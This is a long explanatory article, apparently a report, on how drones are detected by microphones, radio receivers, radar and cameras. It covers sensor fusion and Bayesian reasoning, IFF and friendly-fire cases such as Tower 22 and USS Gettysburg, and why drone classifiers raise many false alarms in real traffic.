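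Ground vehicles are one source of false positives. *EchoHawk* (2026) tests its software on simulated drones and vehicles because their low-frequency overtones overlap. Ukrainian developers' software also mistook a cow's mooing for a missile engine. The team needed a month to solve this "cow problem", according to AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles*.

A microphone's range depends on how loud the aircraft is. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheap microphones picked up a drone at up to 100 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in five seconds. The sound of a Shahed-136's piston engine carries much further. Noise from wind and traffic shortens the range for both.

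*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) reports how well a model detected small drones in sound recordings from combat. The model's ROC AUC was 97.2% for near and medium-distance flights and 93.8% for distant ones. The first figure means that, given one recording with a drone and one without, the model would give the drone recording the higher score 97.2% of the time. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms, which depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. People judged the distances by ear, so the test probably left out drones too faint for them to hear.

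### How a network locates an engine

A single simple microphone can detect that a drone is near but can't locate it. Several microphones can, because sound travels slowly enough, at about 343 metres per second, to reach them at measurably different times. If one microphone picks up a change in the engine note two seconds before another, the drone was about 690 metres closer to the first. That places it somewhere on a curve that passes between the two microphones. A third microphone gives another curve, and the drone was where the curves cross.

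The calculation requires synchronised clocks and a recognisable moment in the sound, which a steady engine note may lack. A cruder method, which needs neither, compares when the sound is loudest at each sensor. If it peaks at one sensor and then, 78 seconds later, at another 4 km away, the drone is flying roughly from the first towards the second at 51 metres per second, the speed of a Shahed-136.

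Ukraine has built a national network on this principle, called Sky Fortress. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), a US Army journal article, describes sensors on mobile-phone masts, each with a microphone in a curved dish the size of a satellite-television dish. An ordinary Android phone originally processed the sound. According to *Acoustic Lily Pads* (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 2024), a US report based partly on interviews with the developers, each sensor analyses the sound on the spot. Within 30 seconds of detection, it sends an alert with its position and the target's type and speed. A central server combines alerts from several sensors to calculate the drone's path, and a neural network filters out false positives. The server sends the result to the air force and to mobile crews with machine guns, and people still decide whether to fire.

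A Shahed-136 flies about 1.5 km in those 30 seconds. Its sound also takes almost nine seconds to reach a sensor 3 km away. The network can therefore direct a crew to the right area, but the gunners need a thermal sight or a searchlight to aim.

By January 2026 the Sky Fortress network had about 14,000 sensors, according to *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's support mission for Ukraine. Spread evenly over the country's roughly 600,000 square kilometres, they would stand about 6.5 km apart. The real spacing is uneven, but a small quadcopter audible at 100 metres could easily pass between them, so the network is useful mainly against aircraft with loud engines.

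### Official and independent figures for Sky Fortress

The best-known result comes from General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe. In 2024 he said that the network had detected about 84 drones in one attack and that Ukrainian forces had shot down all but four, as The War Zone reported. The gunners' success rate was therefore about 95%, not counting any drones that the network missed.

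The network's developers claim that it detects 99.6% of Shaheds and cruise missiles. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance repeats this figure, but other numbers in its report are hard to reconcile with it. According to the report, the network has tracked more than 2,200 Shaheds since mid-2022, while Ukraine had counted 4,630 drones launched against it by February 2024. Even if some of those drones were not Shaheds, the 99.6% probably covers only targets that flew within range of working sensors. Verifying the figure would also require a separate record of the drones that no microphone picked up.

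There is much less independent evidence. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, reported that an acoustic project called Zvook was right only half the time in its first tests. Its creators later said they had reduced false negatives (missed detections) to zero. Davis cites that article but writes that the model has a "zero percent false positive rate", which would mean no false alarms. He also treats Zvook as the original name of Sky Fortress, whereas Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* describes two separate networks. NSATU repeats the 84-drone result, but its paper relies on press reports and was produced with help from AI tools, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

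Foreign trials could provide better evidence. Hecker said that tests in Romania and at Ramstein Air Base in Germany had proved that the sensors work, but he gave no error rates in those remarks. Interfax-Ukraine's *Lithuania tests Ukraine-made SkyFortress system for detecting low-flying drones* reports that Lithuania began its own trial in October 2026 and plans to assess how well the system detects and identifies low-flying drones.

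### How Russia has adapted

The network's developers told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance that Russia had changed the Shahed's sound and altitude, which cut detection to 95.5% until a software update. Davis puts the loss from the changed sound at 3%. Both figures probably come from the developers, but their account is plausible because a classifier that has learned a general pattern can tolerate small changes, and engineers can retrain it on new recordings.

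Retraining can't help if the sound never reaches the microphone. A NATO official said the network covers heights up to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*. Russia later sent many Shaheds above 2,000 metres. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told the Kyiv Independent that radar detects them more easily at that height but machine guns can't reach them. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones fly as low as 10 meters to evade radar* (2026) reported that by June 2026 some were flying only 10 to 20 metres above the ground. Microphones are most useful against drones flying that low, because hills and trees block radar but only muffle sound.

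Jet-powered drones are a newer difficulty because software trained on the sound of piston engines needs new examples to recognize them. They are also faster, so each second of delay matters more. In August 2026 the Ukrainian air force said that jets made up as many as two thirds of the attack drones in some Russian strikes (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). Propeller versions were still more common overall.

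### Radio receivers

Most commercial drones exchange two kinds of radio signal with their pilots. The controller sends commands in short bursts, often hopping between frequencies. The drone sends back video, which carries far more data and takes up a wide band of frequencies almost continuously. Many drones use the same bands as Wi-Fi, around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz.

A receiver records these bands and plots signal strength against frequency and time. The width of the video signal, the length of the bursts and the pattern of hops form a signature. Software then finds the most likely type of drone, either by comparing the signature with a library or by using a neural network trained on labelled recordings. The match may identify only a family of models, because manufacturers use the same radio in several models. Some drones also broadcast a serial number and their position, which the receiver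 can decode if the signal is not encrypted.

The main advantage of radio receivers over radar is range. The drone's signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the distance instead of the fourth power. At four times the distance, the drone's signal is 16 times weaker, while a radar echo is 256 times weaker. A video link that reaches a pilot several kilometres away can reach a defender's receiver at a similar distance if nothing blocks the path. Two receivers with directional antennas can locate the transmitter where their bearings cross. If they also pick up the controller's signal, they can find the pilot.

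A radio receiver's typical false positive is another transmitter. In the US exercise described by Watling and Bronk, for example, a counter-drone system jammed friendly soldiers' radios. More training examples can reduce such mistakes, but they can't help a receiver detect a drone that transmits nothing.

Drones can avoid transmitting radio signals by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries commands and video, or by flying a programmed route. Brooks (2025) reports in *This anti-drone tech is used in Ukraine, NATO airspace after flyovers* that Russia and Ukraine both adopted fibre-optic drones because jamming had become so widespread. A drone on a programmed route may use satellite navigation, but it only receives those signals, so a defender's receiver has no transmission to detect. In *Tracking and Classification of Drones and Birds at a Far Distance*, Mehta, Bolic and colleagues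 therefore consider radio sensing unsuitable for autonomous drones.

Long-range attack drones sometimes transmit radio signals. Some Shaheds now carry cameras and Starlink satellite terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. A terminal aims its beam up at a satellite, so it is harder to detect from the ground than an ordinary video link. Detecting no signal is therefore weak evidence that no drone is nearby.

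### The four sensors compared

The ranges below are rough figures for a small drone unless the table gives another target. They vary widely with equipment and terrain.

| Sensor | Useful range | Weather | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 2–7 km; much less for rotor echoes | works in fog and darkness; heavy rain weakens short wavelengths | bird | drone that hovers or flies behind trees |
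| Camera | up to about 1 km with the lens above; more with a longer one | fog and rain hide the target; thermal cameras work at night | distant bird | drone outside the narrow view or only a few pixels wide |
| Microphone | about 100 m; several km for a Shahed-136 | works in fog and darkness; wind and rain add noise | ground vehicle | quiet or high-flying drone |
| Radio receiver | several km with a clear path | little affected | Wi-Fi or a soldier's radio | drone on a fibre-optic cable or programmed route |

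## Combining the sensors and recognising one's own aircraft

Radars, cameras, microphones and radio receivers tend to fail on different objects, so counter-drone systems combine their evidence, a process called sensor fusion. The software must first work out which reports come from the same object. It can then better estimate where the object is and how likely it is to be a drone. The defenders need other evidence to find out whose drone it is.

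### Matching reports to one object

Suppose two radars, a few kilometres apart, are both tracking something near an air base. The software converts their measurements to positions on one map at one moment. The timing matters because an object flying at 20 metres per second moves 40 metres between reports two seconds apart. Even after these corrections the positions rarely agree exactly, because each radar has a typical measurement error, σ. The software therefore divides the gap between the two positions by the error expected from both radars together:

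d = gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If each radar has a typical error of 50 metres, the expected error in the gap between their tracks is about 71 metres. Two tracks 120 metres apart then have a d (the gap divided by its expected error) of 1.7, which ordinary measurement error could easily explain. Tracks 400 metres apart have a d of 5.7 and almost certainly belong to different objects. A designer might set the limit for a match at 3. Fuller versions of the test also compare height, speed and heading.

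When several drones fly close together, a track from one radar may match several tracks from another. The software then compares the possible pairings and picks the set with the smallest total mismatch. Detections from a camera or microphone that gives only a direction are harder to match, because every object along that line fits. If a radar's north alignment is one degree off, it misplaces an object 6 km away by about 105 metres in every report, and one drone may appear on the display as two.

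Once the software has matched the reports, it gives more weight to the more precise measurement. A radar with a bearing error of half a degree can misplace an aircraft 6 km away by about 52 metres to either side. A camera that measures the bearing to within 0.05 degrees reduces that error to about 5 metres, while the radar still supplies the distance.

### Bayes' rule and shared errors

Bayes' rule describes how far a new report should change the odds that an object is a drone:

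odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a sensor report is the probability of getting that report from a drone, divided by the probability of getting it from something else. If a radar classifier reports "drone" for 90% of drones and 0.9% of all other objects, a "drone" report has a likelihood ratio of 100.

The odds that a tracked object is a threat, before any sensor reports on it, depend on the base rate, the share of all tracked objects that really are threats. If those odds are 1 to 10,000 and every drone counts as a threat, a site where the radar forms about 9,200 tracks an hour, as at the typical Gamekeeper site, would see slightly less than one drone an hour. The example then adds a camera whose classifier has the same error rates as the radar's.

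| Reports of "drone" | Odds of a drone | Probability | Other objects reported per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | – |
| Radar only | 1 to 100 | about 1% | about 83 |
| Radar and camera, independent errors | 1 to 1 | 50% | fewer than 1 |
| Radar and camera, some shared errors | 3 to 100 | about 3% | about 25 |
| Radar and camera, identical errors | 1 to 100 | about 1% | about 83 |

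Two independent reports that each multiply the odds of "drone" by 100 therefore yield only even odds. The reports are independent if the camera is no more likely to misjudge an object when the radar has misjudged it. If both always make the same errors, the camera's report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no information. In the row with some shared errors, the camera repeats 30% of the radar's false reports, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, instead of 100.

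Real sensors can easily share errors. A gull gliding on stiff wings produces no wingbeat for radar to detect, and at a distance it may also look like a small fixed-wing drone on camera. Two classifiers that both use the object's flight path can also make the same mistake. The sensors' separate error rates don't show how often both fail together, so engineers have to point both at the same birds and count the shared errors.

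A sensor's failure to detect something is also evidence. If 60% of the drones in an area transmit radio signals and birds never do, a silent receiver has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which reduces the odds of a drone by a factor of 2.5. Where most drones trail fibre-optic cables, the ratio is close to 1, so silence is almost no evidence against a drone. Software that still uses 0.4 there will give these drones too low a score.

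### Swapped tracks and repeated reports

Tracking software can swap two objects when their paths cross. If a friendly drone and an attack drone pass close to each other on the way to a base, the software may continue each track with the wrong aircraft. The attacker is then labelled "friendly" and the defender's own drone "hostile", so one error produces both a false negative and a false positive. Software can flag tracks that have come close together for re-identification, but a drone with no transponder may provide nothing new to check.

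Counting one report twice makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose a command post sends its radar track to a neighbouring unit, whose software sends it back without recording where it came from. If the command post treats the returned track as a second sensor, it multiplies the odds by 100 again, raising them from 1 in 100 to even, although only one radar has reported anything.

Counting the same measurement twice also makes the calculated position seem more precise than it is. Averaging two independent measurements, each with a 50-metre error, reduces the error to about 35 metres. If the second measurement is a copy of the first, the error stays at 50 metres, but the software still records 35. Later reports of the same drone may then fall outside the limit for a match, and the software starts a second track. Labelling every report with its original sensor and time prevents this. When the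 origin is unknown, more cautious formulas allow for reports that may share data.

### Command software in Denmark and NATO

Some countries are only now joining their sensors into one network. Denmark's sensors at military sites, civilian agencies and critical infrastructure worked in isolation, according to Security Today's *Denmark Chooses Terma for Nationwide Counter Drone Defense System* (2026). Hundreds of reports of drones over Danish bases and airports in autumn 2025 ended up in spreadsheets and emails, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz recounts.

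In August 2026 the Danish defence acquisition agency ordered a command system from Terma, a Danish defence company. In its announcement, reproduced in Soldier Systems' *Denmark Selects Terma to Deliver Nationwide Counter-Drone Defense System* (2026), Terma promises the armed forces and other authorities one shared picture of drone activity. AI will process, classify and prioritise the sensor data, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark procures command system against drones*. Unmanned Airspace reports that the design also accepts sensors and countermeasures from other makers. Each added sensor must be aligned and its error rates measured before the software can weigh its reports properly.

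On 8 October 2026 the agency announced another contract, with the Danish software company Systematic, for two parts of its SitaWare command software. Centrum.cz reports that Terma's system will merge the sensor data, and SitaWare will help staff analyse the merged data and coordinate a response. SitaWare's AI component will search current and past data for patterns and unusual behaviour. The operator will get an assessment of what each object on the map is, how it is behaving, what it resembles and which response makes sense, but a person will still decide whether to act.

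These descriptions rest largely on the suppliers' announcements, so they are better evidence of what Denmark ordered than of how well it will work. Systematic called its contract the first known one of its kind in NATO in its English announcement, but only one of the first in the Danish version. SitaWare is an established product, which Systematic says NATO and more than 50 nations use. Other countries are buying similar software. Rozouvan reported in *DroneShield's new C-UAS C2 system finds customer on NATO's eastern flank* that a system connecting many sites would go to an unnamed country in early 2026.

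NATO tested related tools in Latvia on 29 and 30 October 2026, with more than 30 countries and over 100 companies taking part. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that the AI is meant to sift sensor data and suggest options, while people keep the authority to engage. One aim is to more than halve the time between receiving information and making a decision. NATO describes the work as an experiment, not a purchase.

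NATO also wants national systems to connect without every member buying the same equipment. As more networks exchange tracks, one country's report can more easily come back to it looking like another country's. In both the Danish and the NATO plans, a person makes the final decision, but software influences which tracks that person sees first, and operators may trust its suggestions too much.

### IFF, flight plans and corridors

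An IFF interrogator sends a coded radio signal, normally at 1,030 megahertz, and the aircraft's transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz. Modern military versions encrypt the exchange so that an enemy can't easily forge a reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or using the wrong codes, or the interrogator may be faulty.

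Silence is stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile when more friendly aircraft normally reply. Suppose hostile aircraft never give a valid answer. If 95% of friendly aircraft do, silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 20. If only 10% of friendly drones carry transponders, silence multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

Such errors are much older than small attack drones. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. Inquiries found that the jet's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly and that the Patriot crew lacked training and a necessary piece of equipment, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

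Civil aircraft don't carry military codes, so a failed military IFF check can't distinguish an airliner from an enemy. Many civil aircraft broadcast their identity and position by transponder, and software can compare these with filed flight plans. But civil broadcasts are usually unencrypted, so an attacker can imitate them. An aircraft may also leave its planned route because of weather or an emergency.

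Equipping thousands of cheap drones with military IFF presents other obstacles besides weight and battery power, which Watling and Bronk raise. A transponder might cost more than the drone. Drones often crash behind enemy lines, where the enemy could capture the equipment or its codes. Replies from thousands of drones would crowd the radio channel, and every reply would help an enemy find the aircraft.

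Reserved corridors, where defenders presume that a drone is friendly, need no extra equipment. But an enemy who discovers the route can use it too, and a friendly drone that loses satellite navigation may stray outside it. Alternatively, each drone's control station can send the drone's position to the shared map, which works as long as the drone's link survives and every unit uses a connected network. Poor coordination can endanger a country's own drones even away from a battlefield, as when a US laser hit a US border drone.

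### Tower 22, January 2024

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, unnamed officials blamed a mix-up with a US drone returning to the base. Associated Press' *Preliminary probe suggests drone that killed troops in Jordan was confused* presented this as a possibility, while The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported it more firmly. Watling and Bronk later gave a similar explanation.

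The Army's investigation points to a different failure. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching a friendly drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the friendly drone and kept their surveillance camera on it. The attack drone struck at 5:35. Crew members told investigators that they hadn't seen it on their screens. They said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or considered too far away to matter.

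On this evidence, the crew overlooked or dismissed the attacking drone rather than identifying it as friendly. The American drone held their attention, and the attackers may have timed the strike to its landing. A transponder on the American drone would help a crew that had confused the two aircraft, but it wouldn't make a distracted crew examine the unknown track.

Investigators put much of the blame on the crew and its leaders. They found confusion about roles, poor training and exhaustion after 12-hour shifts. The base had also received a warning of a possible attack about 90 minutes earlier. But the regional Army command had refused to give Tower 22 a better radar or a system that could shoot down drones. The base's only counter-drone defences were electronic, such as jammers.

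The Post's account contains no evidence of an AI error. The radars at Tower 22 did not classify objects as drones. Automatic classification might have drawn the crew's attention to the track in time for them to order everyone into shelter, but a wrong label of "bird" would have reinforced their mistake.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite error in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. Its crew mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement and fired a missile at each. The first missile hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

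USS Gettysburg had several ways to recognise the jets, and many of them had problems. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. According to the Navy investigation, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, IFF displays showed out-of-date information, and IFF replies did not match tracks in the network that combines the force's radar data. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

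The crew did not know that IFF was failing. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they labelled the jets "unknown". In terms of Bayes' rule, their prior odds of "hostile" were too high, and they then gave too much weight to a missing IFF reply. A broken interrogator gets no reply from friendly or hostile aircraft, so a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 1. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* similarly describes crews relying on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

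Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice channel, but the officer on watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

The Navy's two accounts differ on how much the equipment was to blame. The short summary, which SeaWaves reproduces, lists too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the carrier group. The full investigation adds the technical faults but still holds the captain responsible, because he could have understood and reduced both the equipment and the training problems. His ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

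A Navy official told reporters the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, the command and weapons system on these warships. Aegis is highly automated, but neither Air Force Times nor The War Zone mentions machine learning as a cause. The known software failure was in linking IFF replies to tracks, and the captain decided to fire.

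### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The statement did not name the weapon. Kuwait acknowledged the incident and opened a separate investigation, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*.

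Official sources have said little publicly about the cause since then. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* on 24 September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but gives no reason for the error.

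*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that unnamed people suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the F-15s and no longer considered a ground-launched missile the leading explanation. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace.

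Video that appears to show a missile being fired at close range supports the explanation that a fighter shot down the F-15Es, but The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed the footage. A former F/A-18 pilot told the outlet that he couldn't understand how anyone would make this mistake three times. He suggested that a ground controller might have directed the fighter's pilot to the wrong aircraft, though he found even that hard to believe. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, but a former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a missing reply would not have justified firing without signs of hostile intent.

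Iran's armed forces first claimed to have hit a US aircraft that crashed in Kuwait, but the top US general, Dan Caine, said that hostile fire was not responsible. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as F-5 fighter pilots said instead that their low-level raid on a US base had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the American jets. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported the interview and noted that the account of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 was still uncorroborated. CENTCOM's reference to Iranian aircraft is compatible with such a raid but does not establish that it took place or caused the error.

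Kuwait's forces were already on edge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The day before, an Iranian drone that radar failed to detect had killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba, according to an Army investigation reported in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). A missed drone can make defenders quicker to shoot at the next unknown aircraft, but there is no published finding that this happened over Kuwait.

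New Lines Magazine used the shootdown of the F-15Es to warn about military AI, but offered no evidence that AI was involved. It also treated a Patriot missile as the more likely weapon, which later reporting made less plausible. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired at close range, investigators would still need to find out whether command software, a ground controller or the pilot himself first labelled the jets hostile.

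## How reliable the classification is

Even if a drone classifier rarely makes a mistake, most of its alarms can be false, because nearly everything a radar tracks is harmless. Its reliability in use therefore depends on both its error rates and the traffic at the site.

### False alarms among 10,000 tracks

The track counts from the Gamekeeper radar show how heavy that traffic is. Ahmad and colleagues recorded these hourly averages within 7.5 km of the radar, over a 90-degree sector:

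| Site | Tracks per hour |
|---|---|
| National airport in a semi-rural area | 6,532 |
| Dense urban area overlooking a major city | 6,803 |
| Villages, towns and countryside | 9,205 |
| International airport with urban and industrial surroundings | 9,394 |
| Semi-rural area with major roads | 9,863 |
| Urban and semi-rural area with major roads | 11,184 |

Drones are usually rare in such traffic. Suppose a site has 10,000 tracks an hour, one of which is a drone, and the classifier always recognises the drone. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tracks that it labels as drones.

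| False positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 an hour | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | about 10 an hour | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | about 1 an hour | 1 in 2 |
| 0.0004% | about 1 a day | 24 in 25 |

If only one drone came each day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 240 false alarms for every real one. Even at 0.0004%, half the alarms would be false.

The example assumes that each object forms one track and that every harmless object is equally likely to cause an error. In practice, a bird that the radar loses and finds again forms two tracks and can raise two alarms. False alarms also cluster, for instance when a flock passes, so an average of ten an hour may include quiet hours and very busy ones. Covering the whole horizon would take four such sectors and produce roughly four times as many tracks and false alarms.

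The example also assumes that the classifier labels each track only once. The Gamekeeper radar updates every 0.27 seconds, so a one-minute track can receive about 220 labels. If each label had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 20% of harmless tracks would receive at least one "drone" label. An alarm triggered by a single "drone" label would sound about 2,000 times an hour.

Designers reduce this problem by averaging the scores or by requiring several "drone" labels in a row. Both methods remove random errors but add some delay. They help much less with a bird whose echo closely resembles a drone's, because the classifier repeats the same mistake at every update.

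### Sensitivity and the alarm threshold

The operator or designer chooses how high a score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more drones but also raises more false alarms from birds.

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless objects follow a bell curve, and its scores for drones follow another of the same width, centred four standard deviations higher. On a test set with equal numbers of drones and harmless objects, the best threshold classifies 97.7% of them correctly. The table applies the same classifier to the site with 10,000 tracks an hour.

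| Threshold | False positive rate | False alarms | Drones recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the balanced test | 2.3% | about 230 an hour | 98% |
| Higher | 1% | about 100 an hour | 95% |
| Higher still | 0.1% | about 10 an hour | 82% |
| Very high | 0.0004% | about 1 a day | 32% |

A classifier with nearly 98% accuracy would therefore swamp the operators with false alarms, or miss two thirds of the drones if they allowed only one false alarm a day. Real scores do not follow such neat curves. Large gliding birds, which Ahmad and colleagues mention as a source of false alarms, could cause the classifier to miss even more drones at high thresholds.

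Accuracy on real traffic can also be misleading. Software that labelled every track harmless would be 99.99% accurate at this site, even though it would never identify a drone.

Ahmad and colleagues found a similar problem in their 25 live trials. Their experimental classifier was 97% accurate but raised 3.4 false alarms an hour. Each recording contained a test drone, so the four hours of data included about 25 drones, along with 14 false alarms. If each drone raised one alarm, almost two thirds of the alarms were real. At a site with one drone a day, the same false alarm rate would mean about 82 false alarms for each real one.

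Buyers often ask for no more than one false alarm every several days or weeks. Ahmad and colleagues consider this unrealistic for radar alone if it must also find very small drones in built-up or semi-rural areas. They say a system that combines radar with other sensors can meet the requirement. Yet 53% of the 144 counter-drone systems in a survey relied on a single detection method, according to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025).

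The same trade-off applies to the settings that determine what a radar detects in the first place. In 2024 four students at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia tried to retune a GA-9120 radar whose display had been full of noise. Barduson, Carrasco and colleagues, in *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative UAS Detection*, describe three attempts:

- The first reduced the clutter, but in a flight test with four models of rotor drone, the radar detected only the smallest and the largest. It also missed a fixed-wing drone flying back and forth at 54 knots (100 km/h) inside its detection area.
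- The second made it easier for the radar to start a track. The display then showed most of the cars on a nearby road, although the team had set the radar to ignore vehicles, along with bursts of false tracks.
- The third excluded weak echoes and low altitudes. The display was cleaner, but the radar could now miss small or low-flying drones, and the team did not test this setting on drone flights.

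The students called the radar's own classification software "severely unreliable" but gave no error rates. Their project was small, so it illustrates the difficulty of tuning better than it measures this model's performance.

A counter-drone system made a similar error at a public demonstration in Bulgaria in November 2026. The Military Police were showing it to the president and prime minister at the Slivnitsa training ground when it detected a bird instead of the target drone. According to the explanation given on site, as reported by Fakti.bg, the equipment's high sensitivity lets it detect small objects but can also make it register birds as possible threats.

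The Bulgarian system automatically raises an alarm when an object enters a set zone, and it calculates aiming data for jammers. Fakti.bg does not say which sensor detected the bird or whether AI classified it. A less sensitive setting might have ignored the bird, but it might also have detected small drones later or not at all. One demonstration is weak evidence of how reliable the system is, whether or not it includes a mistake like this one.

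### Measures for operators

Ahmad and colleagues propose measures that match an operator's work better than accuracy does. The first is false alarms per hour. They count a harmless track once, however long it is mislabeled, because the operator has to check the object either way. They also calculate the rate separately for each recording, so that good results elsewhere don't hide poor results at one site or during one hour.

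The second measure is the time from the start of a track to the first correct label. This averaged 9 seconds in the live trials. In that time, a drone at 15 metres per second flies about 140 metres and a Shahed-136 about 470 metres. If the radar loses the drone and starts a new track, timing restarts, because the operator has a new unknown object to check. The measure leaves out any time before the radar first formed a track, so the real delay can be longer.

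The farther away an object is when it is correctly classified, the more time is left to respond. In an example from Ahmad and colleagues, a drone flies towards an airport's approach path at 15 metres per second. If the radar recognises it 1.8 km away, controllers have two minutes to warn aircraft, and at 3.6 km they have four. A data sheet may list only the range at which the radar first detects the drone. If that range were 5 km, a reader might expect five and a half minutes' warning, even if the operator learned that the object was a drone only in the last two minutes.

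A label should also be stable. In the experimental classifier's 98% recognition rate, a drone counts as recognized if even one of its hundreds of labels was correct. The classifier was right in 83% of individual updates, which leaves about 38 wrong labels a minute. Those errors might all occur within ten seconds, or they might be scattered and make the label flicker throughout the flight. An operator may dismiss a flickering alarm as a fault, and software that acts on the label may repeatedly start and cancel its response.

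The confidence scores also varied over time. For drones, they averaged 0.76 and typically varied by 0.17. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the score could repeatedly cross the threshold while the same drone was in view.

### Calibration of the confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Of the objects that score 0.85 for drone, 85% should be drones. To test this, engineers sort objects into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that were drones. If 200 objects score about 0.9 but only 120 are drones, the classifier is overconfident by about 0.3 in that range.

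A score can be calibrated on the test data and still be far too high at a real site. The unknown object near the air base, for example, scored 0.85 for drone. If the developers calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of drones and other objects, the evidence favours a drone by 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. But if only one track in 10,000 at the site is a drone, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 1 in 1,800 that this object is one. The score would have to be about 0.9999 for the probability to reach 50%.

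Software can correct the score if it has the share of drones both in the calibration data and at the site. The share at the site is usually a guess, and it can change overnight if an attack becomes likely. Other evidence, such as a straight flight toward the runway, can raise the probability if the classifier has not already used it.

A badly calibrated classifier can still rank objects in the right order, which is enough to decide which track a camera should inspect first. But it is dangerous to use such a classifier with a rule that triggers a weapon or jammer at a fixed score.

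The average score of 0.76 in the live trials covers only drones, so it cannot show whether the score was calibrated. A calibration test would also need the birds and cars that scored around 0.76, with a reliable record of what each object was. Such a record is hard to get in ordinary traffic. At one drone an hour, researchers would need about 100 hours of recordings to capture even 100 drones.

### Why performance drops in the field

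Many published tests use strong radar signals. In the live trials, the drone echoes averaged 35 decibels above the noise. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance weakens the signal by 12 decibels. A 35-decibel signal at 3 km drops to 23 decibels at 6 km. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recognition rates at each signal strength. An overall average depends on how many of the test flights took place close to the radar.

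Because few birds are labelled, the measured false positive rate could be too low or too high. If researchers keep only the birds they can identify easily, they may remove the ones most likely to fool the classifier. Ahmad and colleagues instead labelled every track as harmless unless it matched the test drone's GPS record. This keeps the difficult birds in the data, but it would also label a stranger's drone as harmless and count a correct alarm about it as false.

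Stray drones have turned up during tests. The students at Langley used a receiver for the identity signals that US rules require most drones to broadcast, and it unexpectedly picked up two private drones, one about 2 km away and the other more than 3.5 km away.

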